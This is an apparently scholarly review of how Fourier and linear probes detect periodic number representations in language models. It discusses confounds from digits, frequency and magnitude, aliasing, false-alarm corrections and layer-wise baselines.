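Round numbers are far more common in text than their neighbours. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found 14,819 uses of 100, compared with 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. In their regression for numbers up to a million, which controls for magnitude, being a multiple of ten raises a number's expected frequency about twelvefold, and having a single non-zero digit followed by zeros raises it by a further factor of about 86. Being a multiple of five adds only 6 percent by itself. A slower pattern also appears in the text used to train the OLMo models, where *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that small digits predominate,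 in line with Benford's law on leading digits.

The words around a number also vary with its roundness. Woodin and Winter, in *Numbers in context*, classified 3,600 numbers by how the writer or speaker used them. Round numbers made up 76.4 percent of the numbers used for quantities but 31.1 percent of those used for positions in a sequence.

Finally, numbers can be similar as strings of characters. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) had language models judge the similarity of pairs of numbers and found that the judgments blended numerical distance with edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one string into the other. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that shared characters mattered more than numerical distance for text-embedding models. The edit distance from 17 to 27 is the same as from 17 to 18, so a representation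 organised by edit distance puts numbers with the same last digit near each other.

These properties differ a lot in how much of a Fourier score they could produce alone. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the best linear prediction from each has the following R²:

| Surface property alone | Period 10, cosine | Period 10, sine | Period 100, cosine | Period 100, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit, one-hot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
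| Tens digit, one-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Flag for multiples of ten | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The number n itself | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The flag is a crude stand-in for frequency. It helps predict the cosine but not the sine, because it treats 3 and 7 alike and their sines differ. Frequency is therefore a poor explanation for a high score on both coordinates, while the digits are an excellent one, so the two coordinates are worth reporting separately.

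### Spikes without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues looked for periodic structure in number embeddings e(n) by computing their Fourier spectrum, with ‖F(ν)‖² as the power at frequency ν. The spectrum had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformers such as Mamba, and the word vectors GloVe and FastText.

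The same spikes appeared without a model, when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a single value, the frequency of its token in a training corpus. However, a classifier fitted to these values stayed at chance. The spikes are roughly what one would expect from the corpus counts, which peak at every multiple of ten and therefore have power at period 10 and its fractions.

Their Theorem 1 explains why a spike can coexist with a failed classifier, as it did in their LSTM. Sort the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into classes by their remainder r after division by T. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of class r and μ the average of all embeddings. Two scatter matrices then describe the layout:

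S_B = (1/T) Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σᵣ Σₙ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, with n running over class r

S_B measures how far apart the class averages lie, and S_W measures how widely numbers scatter around their own class average. Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics, which are the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. Fu and colleagues prove that the trace of S_B equals Φ_T/N, so the power depends only on the class averages.

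According to the theorem, a linear probe can't classify n mod T above chance if the power Φ_T is zero, but no amount of power guarantees that it can. The first claim holds for the logistic regression that the researchers fit, because its best weights are zero when all class averages coincide, but it doesn't hold for every linear rule. For example, if three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd numbers all sit at 0, both averages are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly.

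To prove that power is not enough, they construct an embedding with a single coordinate. Every n is r + mT, where m counts the complete cycles below n, and the embedding is

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Take T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999. With B = 0.03, the second term never reaches 3, so the ten classes form ten separate clusters and a linear classifier gets every number right. With B = 50, the number 17 sits at 85, 18 at 90 and 27 at 135. The classes now follow one another along the line as 0, 1, 2, up to 9, and then start again, a hundred times over. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals for ten classes, which limits its accuracy to

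1/T + (T − 1)/N = 0.109

or barely better than guessing. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing B moves all ten class averages by the same amount.

The construction also shows that a good classifier score doesn't guarantee a good Fourier score. With B = 0.03 the classifier is perfect, but a linear regression on the same coordinate has an R² of about 0.06 for the period-10 cosine and 0.57 for the sine, because its predictions lie on a straight line and can't match points on a circle.

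In many dimensions, what matters is the largest eigenvalue λ of S_W⁻¹S_B, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along the best direction. At period 2 this converts exactly into the R² of a probe without a penalty, on the data used to fit it:

R² = λ/(1 + λ)

A λ of 9 gives a score of 0.90, and a λ a hundred times smaller gives 0.08. In the LSTM of Fu and colleagues, λ at period 10 was two orders of magnitude smaller than in the transformer, because the periodic signal lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit already varied widely. When the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input, this variation became much more even and the classifier's accuracy rose well above chance.

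Fu and colleagues conclude that inferring modular structure from a spectrum is "unreliable", and they name earlier papers that did so. One is by Zhou and three colleagues, all of whom are among the five people who wrote the new paper. The criticism is fair to Zhou and colleagues' work on Phi-2 and GPT-J, where the evidence that the models used periodic features was a sparse Fourier pattern in the modules' outputs. It is less fair to another paper they name, by Nanda and colleagues, who supported their spectral evidence with ablations.

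### Which statistics make the last digit readable

To find out where readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained their transformer on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens. The scores below are Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The original network's score of 85.4 for n mod 10 corresponds to about 87 percent accuracy.

| Training condition | What the network can no longer learn from | κ for n mod 10 |
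|---|---|---|
| Original text | | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view at once | Many interactions between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Long-range context | 72.0 |
| At most one number in view at once | All interactions between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | Everything except adjacent pairs | 40.6 |
| Swap Numbers: runs of numbers from other documents | The link between a number and its surrounding words | 28.8 |
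| Unigram Replace: numbers drawn at random by frequency | Everything except frequency | Chance |

The spikes remained after all these changes, including Unigram Replace. Frequency alone is enough to produce a spike, but a readable last digit requires information about which numbers and words occur together. Even simple methods that use this information can partly recover the digit. The word-vector method word2vec, trained on the same text, reached a κ of 29.3, and a table of normalised co-occurrence counts reached 27.1.

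Periodic features can also arise without text. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokeniser split them into groups of three, the classifiers recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, perhaps with a carry, so the task itself is periodic. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the classifiers stayed near chance and the spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random seed. Training on base-15 addition instead made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable.

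Large models encode more than a number's last digit. A linear classifier for n mod 3 reached a κ of 99.8 on the embeddings of Llama-3-8B, and one for n mod 7 reached 84.4 on those of DeepSeek-V3. No single digit determines either remainder. These results are harder to explain by spelling than any result at period 10, although they could still come from subtler regularities in how people use numbers.

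These measurements all compare spectra with classifiers, mostly on token embeddings, and none tests whether a network uses the remainders. The closest evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment in which the original network learned six- and nine-digit addition markedly faster than the Unigram Replace network. But Unigram Replace had also removed everything else that text could teach about numbers, so the difference can't be attributed specifically to readable remainders.

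### Why co-occurrence produces sines and cosines

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive periodic features from word counts. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear near each other. Their assumption is a translation symmetry:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ · C̃(distance between i and j)

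For the months, this means that March and May attract each other as strongly as October and December, once one allows for how common each month is. Methods such as word2vec learn, to a good approximation, the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix. Under the symmetry, each entry of that matrix is some function C(d) of the distance d alone. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave on a closed cycle gives

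Σ_d C(d) cos(k(x + d)) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(kd)] · cos(kx)

because C(d) = C(−d) makes the sine terms cancel. The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector, and the constant in brackets is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sines. The embeddings are therefore sines and cosines of the position on the cycle, without any arithmetic having taken place. Neighbouring months co-occur most, which gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue, and the first two components form a circle.

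Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes for months, historical years and places agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of language models. The circle of months remained in embeddings of moderate size even after they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Deleting the direct evidence for a periodic feature from training text therefore may not remove the feature.

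They also prove that linear decoding should be easy. If a probe uses the r largest components, its squared error in recovering a coordinate falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for dates and 2 for places. The probe in effect adds up sine waves to approximate a straight line, and a few slow waves already get close.

The theory needs a further assumption to produce a strong period-10 wave. If C(d) only declines with distance, long-period waves dominate and short-period waves are weak. Numbers ten apart would have to appear together more often than numbers nine apart, as they presumably do in runs such as 10, 20, 30. A bump in C(d) at every multiple of ten raises the eigenvalues at periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, the same periods that Zhou and colleagues found in language models. The match is suggestive, and counting number pairs in a large corpus would test the assumption.

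### The same probe on fixed word vectors

Barenholtz used this kind of explanation to build a baseline for published probing results, rerunning ridge probes on fixed word vectors with the original items and split. Probes on the word vectors predicted the year a historical figure died with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with the published 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-2.

Part of that gap comes from ambiguous names, since averaging the vectors for "George" and "Bush" doesn't identify which George Bush is meant. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article. These scored 0.80, about the same as Llama-2-7B's 0.82 on the same people. On the coordinates of places, they scored 0.79, which matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, but was 0.11 below Llama-2-7B. The comparison favours the fixed vectors, because they are already matched to the right person or place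 and come from the same encyclopedia as the test items, but it still shows that such scores don't require any processing in context.

What a score consists of matters just as much for numbers. A predictor given only a place's country has an R² of 0.96 for latitude, and one given only a person's century has an R² of 1.00 for year of death. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Most of the high R² came from sorting items into groups, which word associations do well.

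The last digit plays the same role for integers as the country does for places. Countries leave 4 percent of the variance in latitude unexplained, so one can test whether a model captures that remainder. The last digit fully determines a period-10 feature, so no variation remains for testing whether a network has a "real" circle.

### Fitting the surface properties first

The usual remedy for a confound is to give it the first chance to explain the target. For numbers, the researcher would assemble a one-hot code for each digit, n and log n, the logarithm of the number's frequency in a corpus, and its length in tokens. The same ridge regression, on the same folds, then runs twice, once on these features alone and once with the activations added. The quantity to report is

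gain = R²(surface features and activations) − R²(surface features)

At period 10 on a number token, the gain is zero whatever the network does, because the digits alone already give an R-squared of 1. Zero is the correct result, since this target can't distinguish a learned circle from a written digit. Other targets can, such as the cosine at period 3. It depends on the sum of all the digits, and a linear fit on the separate digits explains almost none of it.

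The equals sign is a better place to probe. The surface features there are the digits of a and b, and the target is the cosine of their sum. Over a complete grid of a and b, knowing only one of the numbers gives no information about the last digit of the sum. A linear fit on both sets of digits therefore has an R² of 0, so a score of 0.9 on the equals sign shows that the model has combined the two numbers.

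A high R-squared in the later layers doesn't show that the model combined the input numbers on a circle. In those layers, the activation has to favour the token the model is about to write, such as 42, over the others. If the output vectors for 32, 42 and 52 resemble one another, the probe would find the last digit even in a network that looked up the answer in a table. A suitable baseline is the same probe's score on the output vectors of the answer tokens.

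*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, which studies how models keep count, already uses a magnitude baseline. It decodes the count with a linear probe and computes the periodic targets from that estimate. Probes could read period 10 at the last site tested in every model, but they beat the baseline in only two.

### Reversing the regression

A gain in R² measures how well one can predict the target, not how much of the activation the feature accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) estimate the second quantity with an encoding probe, a ridge regression that predicts the activations from a set of interpretable features. They fit it with all the features, refit it with one group left out, and take the rise in unexplained variance, 1 − R², as that group's own contribution. This contribution excludes any variance that the remaining groups can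 also explain.

They tried this on BERT, an early text model, and on the speech model wav2vec2. An ordinary probe of wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5 percent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. But in the encoding probe, phonetic features contributed more than the speaker's identity. The two probes differed more sharply on a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from its top layers, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers, so a feature can be readable even when it makes up a negligible share of what a layer holds.

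Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix fit was also a regression that predicted activations from functions of the number. Adding digits, frequency and token length as competing groups of predictors would show what the sines and cosines explain that the others don't. However, the sine and cosine pairs at periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5, the cosine at period 2 and an intercept span the same space as a one-hot code of the last digit. If a regression includes both these periodic functions and the last-digit code, removing either group doesn't lower R-squared, so the comparison would attribute no unique variance to either.

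How the explained variance divides among the periods is more informative. Ten equally strong on-off units spread it evenly over the nine dimensions, with 22 percent in each of the four sine-cosine pairs and 11 percent at period 2, whereas a single circle puts all of it at period 10. Real activations will probably fall between these two, and where they fall is evidence about the code that no forward probe at period 10 can provide.

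Shen and colleagues caution that a group with more columns can explain more variance, so rankings of groups of very different sizes are rough. Their method is purely observational, like any other probe.

### Learned from text and used anyway

One reply is that a network may use a feature regardless of where the feature came from. The model learned its number embeddings from text, and its later layers had to learn arithmetic from those embeddings. If co-occurrence had already arranged the numbers by last digit, training would probably have made use of that. Karkada and colleagues, who trace the geometry to word statistics, think models use it in their computations.

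Errors in arithmetic give this reply some support. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add several numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. When the correct answer was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831. A model that worked with a single estimate of magnitude should be more likely to make small errors, such as 831. The pattern fits a computation that handles digits separately, whether the model represents them with circles or on-off units.

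Feucht and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They changed the features that their addition probes had found in Llama-3.1-8B, and this steered the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The probes had not been trained on those tasks, and a twelve-month cycle gives no reason to use a decimal code. So at least in this model, a code that could have come from text statistics does affect the answers.

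Text statistics alone can't explain how much a model uses its periodic structure. Llama and Gemma both learned from text full of decimal numerals, and both have visible periodic structure. But in the comparison by Juan and colleagues, that structure carried most of the causal effect in Llama and only a minority of it in Gemma.

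## How does the choice of periods change the score?

The same R-squared is much easier for a Fourier probe to reach at some periods than at others. A score of 0.9 at period 100 may need little more than a rough encoding of the number's size, while the same score at period 10 needs either the last digit or a much more exact encoding of size. High scores at several periods can also have a common cause, so they may amount to a single finding.

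### Long periods and the size of the number

Language models encode the size of a number as well as its digits. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for 0 to 99 change roughly linearly with the number along the direction in which they vary most. A probe can use that linear relationship to predict any wave with a long enough period.

For the numbers 0 to 99 and a period of 200, the cosine falls steadily from 1 to almost −1, so n alone predicts it with an R² of 0.99. The sine rises and falls once, so a straight line is useless, but n and n² together reach 0.997. A linear probe can't square n, but if the line of activations is slightly curved, the curve adds a second direction that the probe can use in place of n².

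When exactly k cycles fit into the range, the scores are approximately

R² of the sine from n ≈ 6/(π²k²)

R² of the cosine from n and n² ≈ 90/(π⁴k⁴)

These are 0.61 and 0.92 at period 100 (k = 1), and 0.006 and 0.0001 at period 10 (k = 10). The table compares them with the best linear prediction from the two digits, each one-hot encoded separately.

| Period | n and n², cosine | n and n², sine | Two digits, cosine | Two digits, sine |
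|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The cosine at period 20 is the only target here that neither explanation can account for. It depends on the last digit combined with whether the tens digit is odd, and a sum of separate digit codes can't express that combination. The sine at the same period is positive in one block of ten numbers and negative in the next, so the tens digit predicts most of it.

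Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of long periods but included one. They took 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the spectrum of GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers, and added 100 because the signal there was strong and the period suits a base-10 system. However, a spectrum of 360 numbers has values at periods 120 and 90 and none in between, so it can't single out 100. Their helix also includes n as a separate term, which absorbs the linear part of the number's size. The cosine at period 100 remains, and from 0 to 99 it is nearly a parabola. Some of the apparent cycle at period 100 could therefore be a non-periodic curve in how the activations vary with size.

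"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" compares the helix with a polynomial that has the same number of terms. It replaces the activation for a number with each fit's approximation and measures how much this raises the model's raw score for the correct sum. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21 and the polynomial by 3.09. An activation that changes smoothly with the number's size is therefore not enough to explain how GPT-J adds. But the helix was tested with all four periods at once, and the short ones could account for the whole gap.

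If a and b each run from 0 to 99 in every combination, their sum has zero correlation with both period-100 targets, so a linear probe gets an R-squared of zero from the size of the sum alone. But if the activation also marks whether the sum has three digits, the probe can subtract 100 from sums of 100 or more. That leaves the last two digits as a number, and the R-squared for the sine is 0.61 again. Such a mark is plausible, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp jump at 100 in GPT-J's leading direction.

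### How precise is an R-squared of 0.9?

A long period also makes the same score less precise. If the probe's errors spread evenly in all directions around the true point on the circle, the typical error in n is

(T/2π) · √((1 − R²)/2)

With an R² of 0.9, the angle is off by about 13 degrees whatever the period, which is 0.4 of a unit at period 10 and 3.6 units at period 100. A probe identifies the right number about 95 percent of the time if its typical error is a quarter of a unit, which requires an R² of 0.95 at period 10 and 0.9995 at period 100.

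An error of 3.6 units is still small enough to be useful. If another circle gives the last digit, the slow circle only has to give the right decade, which it would do in most cases. But the period with the highest R² is not necessarily the one the network encodes most exactly.

Levy and Geva failed to recover whole numbers from a single circle with 2,000 steps. By the same formula, even a probe with an R² of 0.97 would have a typical error of 40 units, so its accuracy would be only about 1 percent. They rightly conclude that such a circle is too inaccurate for arithmetic, but their result doesn't show that the slow wave is absent.

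### One digit, five periods

A function of the last digit can contain only a few distinct periods, because very fast waves match slower ones at whole numbers. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide to finding periods in astronomical measurements, explains this effect, called aliasing, for evenly spaced samples. For integers, the shortest distinguishable period is 2. For example, cosines of periods 10/9 and 10 are equal at every integer, and the corresponding sines differ only in sign.

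A one-hot code for the last digit spans only the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. High scores at periods 2, 5 and 10 can all come from such a code, so they don't count as three independent findings.

The reverse doesn't hold, because none of the five waves is a linear function of the others. A network can have a strong wave at one period and a weak one at another. Fu and colleagues found something like this in their 300-million-parameter transformer. On their chance-corrected scale, a linear classifier scored 96.1 for n mod 2, 85.4 for n mod 10 and only 63.5 for n mod 5. The score can be lower for n mod 5 than for n mod 10, even though n mod 10 determines n mod 5, because a classifier for n mod 5 has to put 2 and 7 in the same class. The waves at periods 10, 10/3 and 2 all change sign between 2 and 7, so they cancel in the class average and leave only periods 5 and 5/2, while the classifier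 for n mod 10 can use all five.

A classifier's score for one period can also come partly from a shorter period. A classifier that used only whether n is even or odd would be right about n mod 4 half the time, which is 33.3 on the scale Fu and colleagues use. The transformer's score of 34.9, which they describe as nontrivial, is only 1.6 points higher. Parity would not raise the score of a Fourier probe at period 4, because it does not help predict either coordinate.

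Testing periods 10/3 and 5/2 would help distinguish a categorical digit code from one that uses only a few waves. If the network has one on-off unit for each digit, the probe will score well at both periods. If it has only the waves in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, both scores will be near zero when measured over complete cycles. Feucht and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their scan covered only whole-number periods. Zhou and colleagues found a peak near 2.5 in GPT-2-XL, which gives some reason to run the test.

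Period 2 needs its own rule, because its sine is zero at every integer and so its R² is undefined. Feucht and colleagues average the sine and cosine scores at each period from 2 upwards, so their value at period 2 depends on how the software scores a constant target. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* has a similar problem, because it tests period 2 and requires a good score on both sine and cosine.

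Omitting some of the five periods may also matter when researchers edit a digit. To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the period-10 circles that their probes decode, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "x+0=" and reversed the sign of both coordinates of one digit's circle at layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1 percent for a random number. About half of the results were close to the intended number, for instance with the edited digit off by one.

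The other periods may explain the near misses. Adding 5 changes a digit's parity, but reversing the period-10 circle leaves the parity signal unchanged. Suppose that a digit's code consists of a circle at period 10, a circle at period 5 and a parity coordinate, all equally strong. After the edit, the digits that best match the code are 4 and 6 steps from the original, each one away from the intended digit. Each has a match of 2.1, compared with 1 for the intended digit. Levy and Geva suggest other causes, such as a second representation of the number or information that had already propagated before layer 3. Checking whether the near misses kept the original digit's parity would test the parity explanation.

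### Neighbouring periods as controls

Fitting the same probe at periods 9 and 11 can test whether period 10 is special, but only if the range of numbers is long enough to tell the periods apart. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* explains that measurements at two frequencies are not independent if the frequencies differ by less than about one divided by the length of the range. For the numbers 0 to 99, that limit is about 0.01 cycles per step.

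The frequencies of periods 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, which is nearly enough to make them independent. A perfect period-10 circle predicts the period-11 targets with an R² of only 0.01. The overlap grows quickly at longer periods. A perfect period-20 circle predicts the period-21 targets with an R² of 0.83, and a perfect period-100 circle predicts the period-110 targets with an R² of 0.98. The nearest frequencies independent of period 100 are period 50 and a constant, so no period above 50 is a proper control for it.

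This explains part of what Feucht and colleagues found in their scan, which showed clear scores at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 and a strong but "more diffuse" signal at longer periods. A perfect circle at period 100 would look diffuse too. The only remedy is a longer range of numbers. The astronomy guide suggests one full cycle over the range as the lowest frequency worth testing, but even that limit is lenient here because n and n² predict a single cycle so well.

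### Scanning every frequency

Scanning all periods avoids having to choose a few in advance, but whole-number periods cover the frequencies poorly. The guide gives equally spaced periods as an example of a bad choice. Feucht and colleagues' sums run from 2 to 200, which allows about 100 independent frequencies, but their periods from 2 to 150 cover only about 25 of these. The 101 periods from 50 to 150 span fewer than three independent frequencies, while about 33 lie between periods 2 and 3, where they tested nothing.

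A better approach is to scan the frequencies k/N, with k from 1 to N/2, over a range of N consecutive numbers. If N is a multiple of 10, this grid includes all five of the last digit's periods, and the targets are uncorrelated. The researcher can also plot the score that n and n² would produce at each frequency. That score drops quickly after the first few frequencies.

A scan of this kind needs a correction for the number of frequencies tried. Astronomers use the false-alarm probability, the chance that noise alone would produce a peak as high as the observed one somewhere in the scan:

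1 − (1 − p)^M

Here p is the false-alarm probability at a single frequency and M is the number of independent frequencies. *Detectability of Extrasolar Planets in Radial Velocity Surveys* gives M as half the number of data points when the data are evenly spaced. With 100 numbers, M is 50, and a p of 0.01 gives an overall false-alarm probability of 39 percent. *Significance Tests for Periodogram Peaks* (2007) adds that testing more frequencies can raise this probability only to a limit, because a finite series has a limited number of independent frequencies. Fitting 1,000 periods to 100 numbers therefore gives a false-alarm probability not much higher than fitting 50.

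There is no simple formula for p with ridge probes, so simulation is the practical method. The planet-detection study repeats the scan on data without a signal, records the highest peak each time, and counts how often that peak is higher than the one in the real data. For probes of numbers, random features that vary smoothly from one number to the next would be a better stand-in for signal-free data than shuffled features.

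A few peaks in a spectrum are not remarkable by themselves, because the background may not be flat. Štefánik and colleagues computed spectra for random word pieces, which have no numerical order, and found that these were also concentrated at a handful of frequencies. They suspect that the way they sampled the pieces caused this. The spectra of numbers were much more concentrated, so the comparison still supports a real difference between numbers and random word pieces.

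### A null for smooth change

*A minimal probe of task modeling* directly tests whether an encoding of magnitude could produce a periodic score. It probes six open-weight models at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 while they count repeated items, and compares each probe with a magnitude baseline called a smoothness null. This baseline uses the cosine and sine of a linear estimate of the count.

How demanding the null is depends on the precision of the estimate. If the errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of σ, the null's average R² over the two coordinates at period P is about

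2·exp(−2π²σ²/P²) − 1

The typical error of the count estimates ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items across models and layers. At period 10, an error of 0.2 gives the null a score of 0.98, which is almost impossible to beat. An error of 1 gives 0.64, and an error of 3.2 gives −0.73, which almost any probe would beat. The estimates were less precise in the last layer than in the early ones, so the null was generally easier to beat there, but the period-10 score still exceeded the null's in only two of the six models.

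A network with both a precise line and a real circle could still fail to beat the null, because the null takes the cosine of an estimate, a nonlinear step that the linear probe can't perform. A network could also beat the null without having a circle, because the null uses a single estimate of size, while activations that change smoothly in many directions let a probe interpolate more accurately.

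In the earliest layers tested, a classifier for the last digit of the count chose a neighbouring digit 27 to 79 percent of the time, as expected if the activations changed gradually with the count. Such mistakes were less common in the second half of the network, where the classifier was right 33 to 42 percent of the time in two models and 61 to 85 percent in three others, compared with at most 22 percent for shuffled labels. Some models therefore seem to develop a digit code in their later layers, though editing the periodic features almost never changed their answers.

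In this experiment, the models could count reliably over ranges of only 28 to 71 values, so a wave of period 20 may complete as few as 1.4 cycles. Scores at that period therefore have all the problems of long periods, even though 20 would be short in a study of numbers up to 1,000.

### Learning the functions instead of choosing them

A researcher can also let the data choose the target. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced the Manifold Probe, which learns a function f of the concept together with the weights that predict it. For concept values zᵢ and activations xᵢ, it minimises

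Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

The first penalty is the usual one on the weights, and J(f) penalises functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. After the most predictable function, each subsequent one is the most predictable function uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The problem can be solved exactly using eigenvectors, and each function gets an R² on test data.

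Modell applied the Manifold Probe to Llama-2-7B with the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, using half for training. At every layer, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, so an ordinary linear probe would have found it. The Manifold Probe also found other functions. Modell rotated the best five to make each one zero over as many years as possible, and the rotated functions separated the decades, with test R² values of 0.34 to 0.44. This rotation favours functions concentrated in a few years, so the separation into decades partly reflects a choice made after the fit.

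Modell suggests modular arithmetic as another use of the method. The default penalty J(f) would be a poor fit there, because it is the integral of the squared second derivative. For a wave of period T, this is proportional to 1/T⁴, so a wave of period 10 gets 10,000 times the penalty of one of period 100. The probe would therefore favour the long periods that a number's size already explains. The method accepts any set of basis functions and any quadratic penalty, so for numbers one could use sines and cosines at the frequencies k/N and penalise them all equally.

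The shortage of data is harder to fix. The method assumes many more examples than activation dimensions, and Modell estimates that this could mean tens of thousands of examples for a large model. But a model has only one embedding for each number. Modell recommends reducing small datasets to their principal components before applying the method.

If a model represented the last digit with a one-hot code, the Manifold Probe would find nine equally predictable functions and return an arbitrary mixture of them. A researcher could rotate the mixture into sine waves or into indicators for individual digits, and the R² values would be equally high either way.

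## What does a rise in the score from layer to layer show?

Researchers usually fit a separate Fourier probe at every layer and plot the held-out R² against depth. Such plots go back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For an addition prompt, a typical curve stays near zero in the early layers, climbs over a few middle layers and then levels off. The climb may suggest that the network computes the feature in those layers. Feucht and colleagues, for example, report that their periodic features emerge in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in agreement with their interventions.

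A rise in the score shows only that the feature has become linearly readable at that position by that depth. Any further conclusion requires knowing the same probe's scores on the input embeddings, on an untrained network, at other token positions, and on the two numbers being added.

### Comparing with the input

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, fitted two linear classifiers at every layer of Google's Gemma 3 1B. One separated positive from negative adjectives. It classified every test prompt correctly at the embedding and at almost all later layers, though its accuracy fell to about 96 to 98 percent in the deepest ones. None of the test adjectives had appeared in training, but words like "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings, so the classifier didn't need any further computation by the transformer.

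The other classifier had to account for negation, labeling "not terrible" as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the "not" alone predicts this label. Accuracy was 50 percent (chance) at the embedding, 73 percent at layer 4, and 100 percent at layer 8. Both classifiers reached a perfect score, and only the comparison with the embedding shows that the model had to compute the label that depends on negation.

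At the equals sign of "a+b=", comparing later layers with layer 0 is too easy a test. The embedding there is the same for every prompt, so R² can't be above zero at layer 0. Any later rise might mean only that attention has copied in information about a and b. A fairer baseline is a probe on the concatenated embeddings of a and b.

Probing other token positions is useful too. A positive score for the sum on the token for a can only come from the information that a alone carries about the sum. The model could already have added the two numbers on the token for b, which a curve that covers only the equals sign would not show.

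### Why copied operands can't predict the sum

Suppose that the layers so far have only copied the two operands to the equals sign, so that the activation is u(a) + v(b) for some vectors u and v. Whatever its weights, a linear probe then predicts f(a) + g(b), a function of a plus a function of b. The target is

cos(2π(a+b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

which is made of products. Let a and b be independent, each equally likely to have any remainder modulo T. Then for any function f,

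E[f(a) cos(2π(a+b)/T)] = E_a[f(a) · E_b[cos(2π(a+b)/T)]] = 0

The inner average is zero because, for a fixed a, the sum a + b takes every remainder equally often as b varies, and the cosines over a complete cycle sum to zero. The same argument applies to g(b) and to the sine. No prediction of the form f(a) + g(b) is correlated with the target, so the best one is a constant and its R² is zero.

At period 2, the target is whether the sum is even, which it is when a and b are both even or both odd. This has the same exclusive-or structure as Leung's negation task.

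The result is exact for all six periods Feucht and colleagues highlight (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), because they used numbers from 1 to 100 and each period divides 100. If the prompts cover every pair, a high score for the sum means that something before the probe combined the two numbers nonlinearly. This could be an MLP, or attention weights that depend on one number and multiply information about the other.

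This is the strongest conclusion that a rise in R² supports on its own. The rise does not show whether the network used trigonometry or a lookup table.

Plotting the same score for a and b separately gives some evidence about where the network added them. If both numbers are readable at the equals sign a few layers before their sum, the network may well have added them there. If only the sum ever becomes readable there, the network more likely added them at another position and copied the result.

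### Long periods and small sums

The argument holds only if the numbers cover complete cycles. When a and b run from 1 to 100 and the period is 150, the longest in the scan by Feucht and colleagues, each ranges over only two thirds of a cycle. The best prediction of the form f(a) + g(b), which includes no interaction between a and b, then has an R² of about 0.29.

At period 100 the cycles are complete, but the nonlinear step can be as simple as a single threshold on the size of the sum, like the mark for three-digit sums in the previous section. Applying that threshold is very different from adding the numbers as angles.

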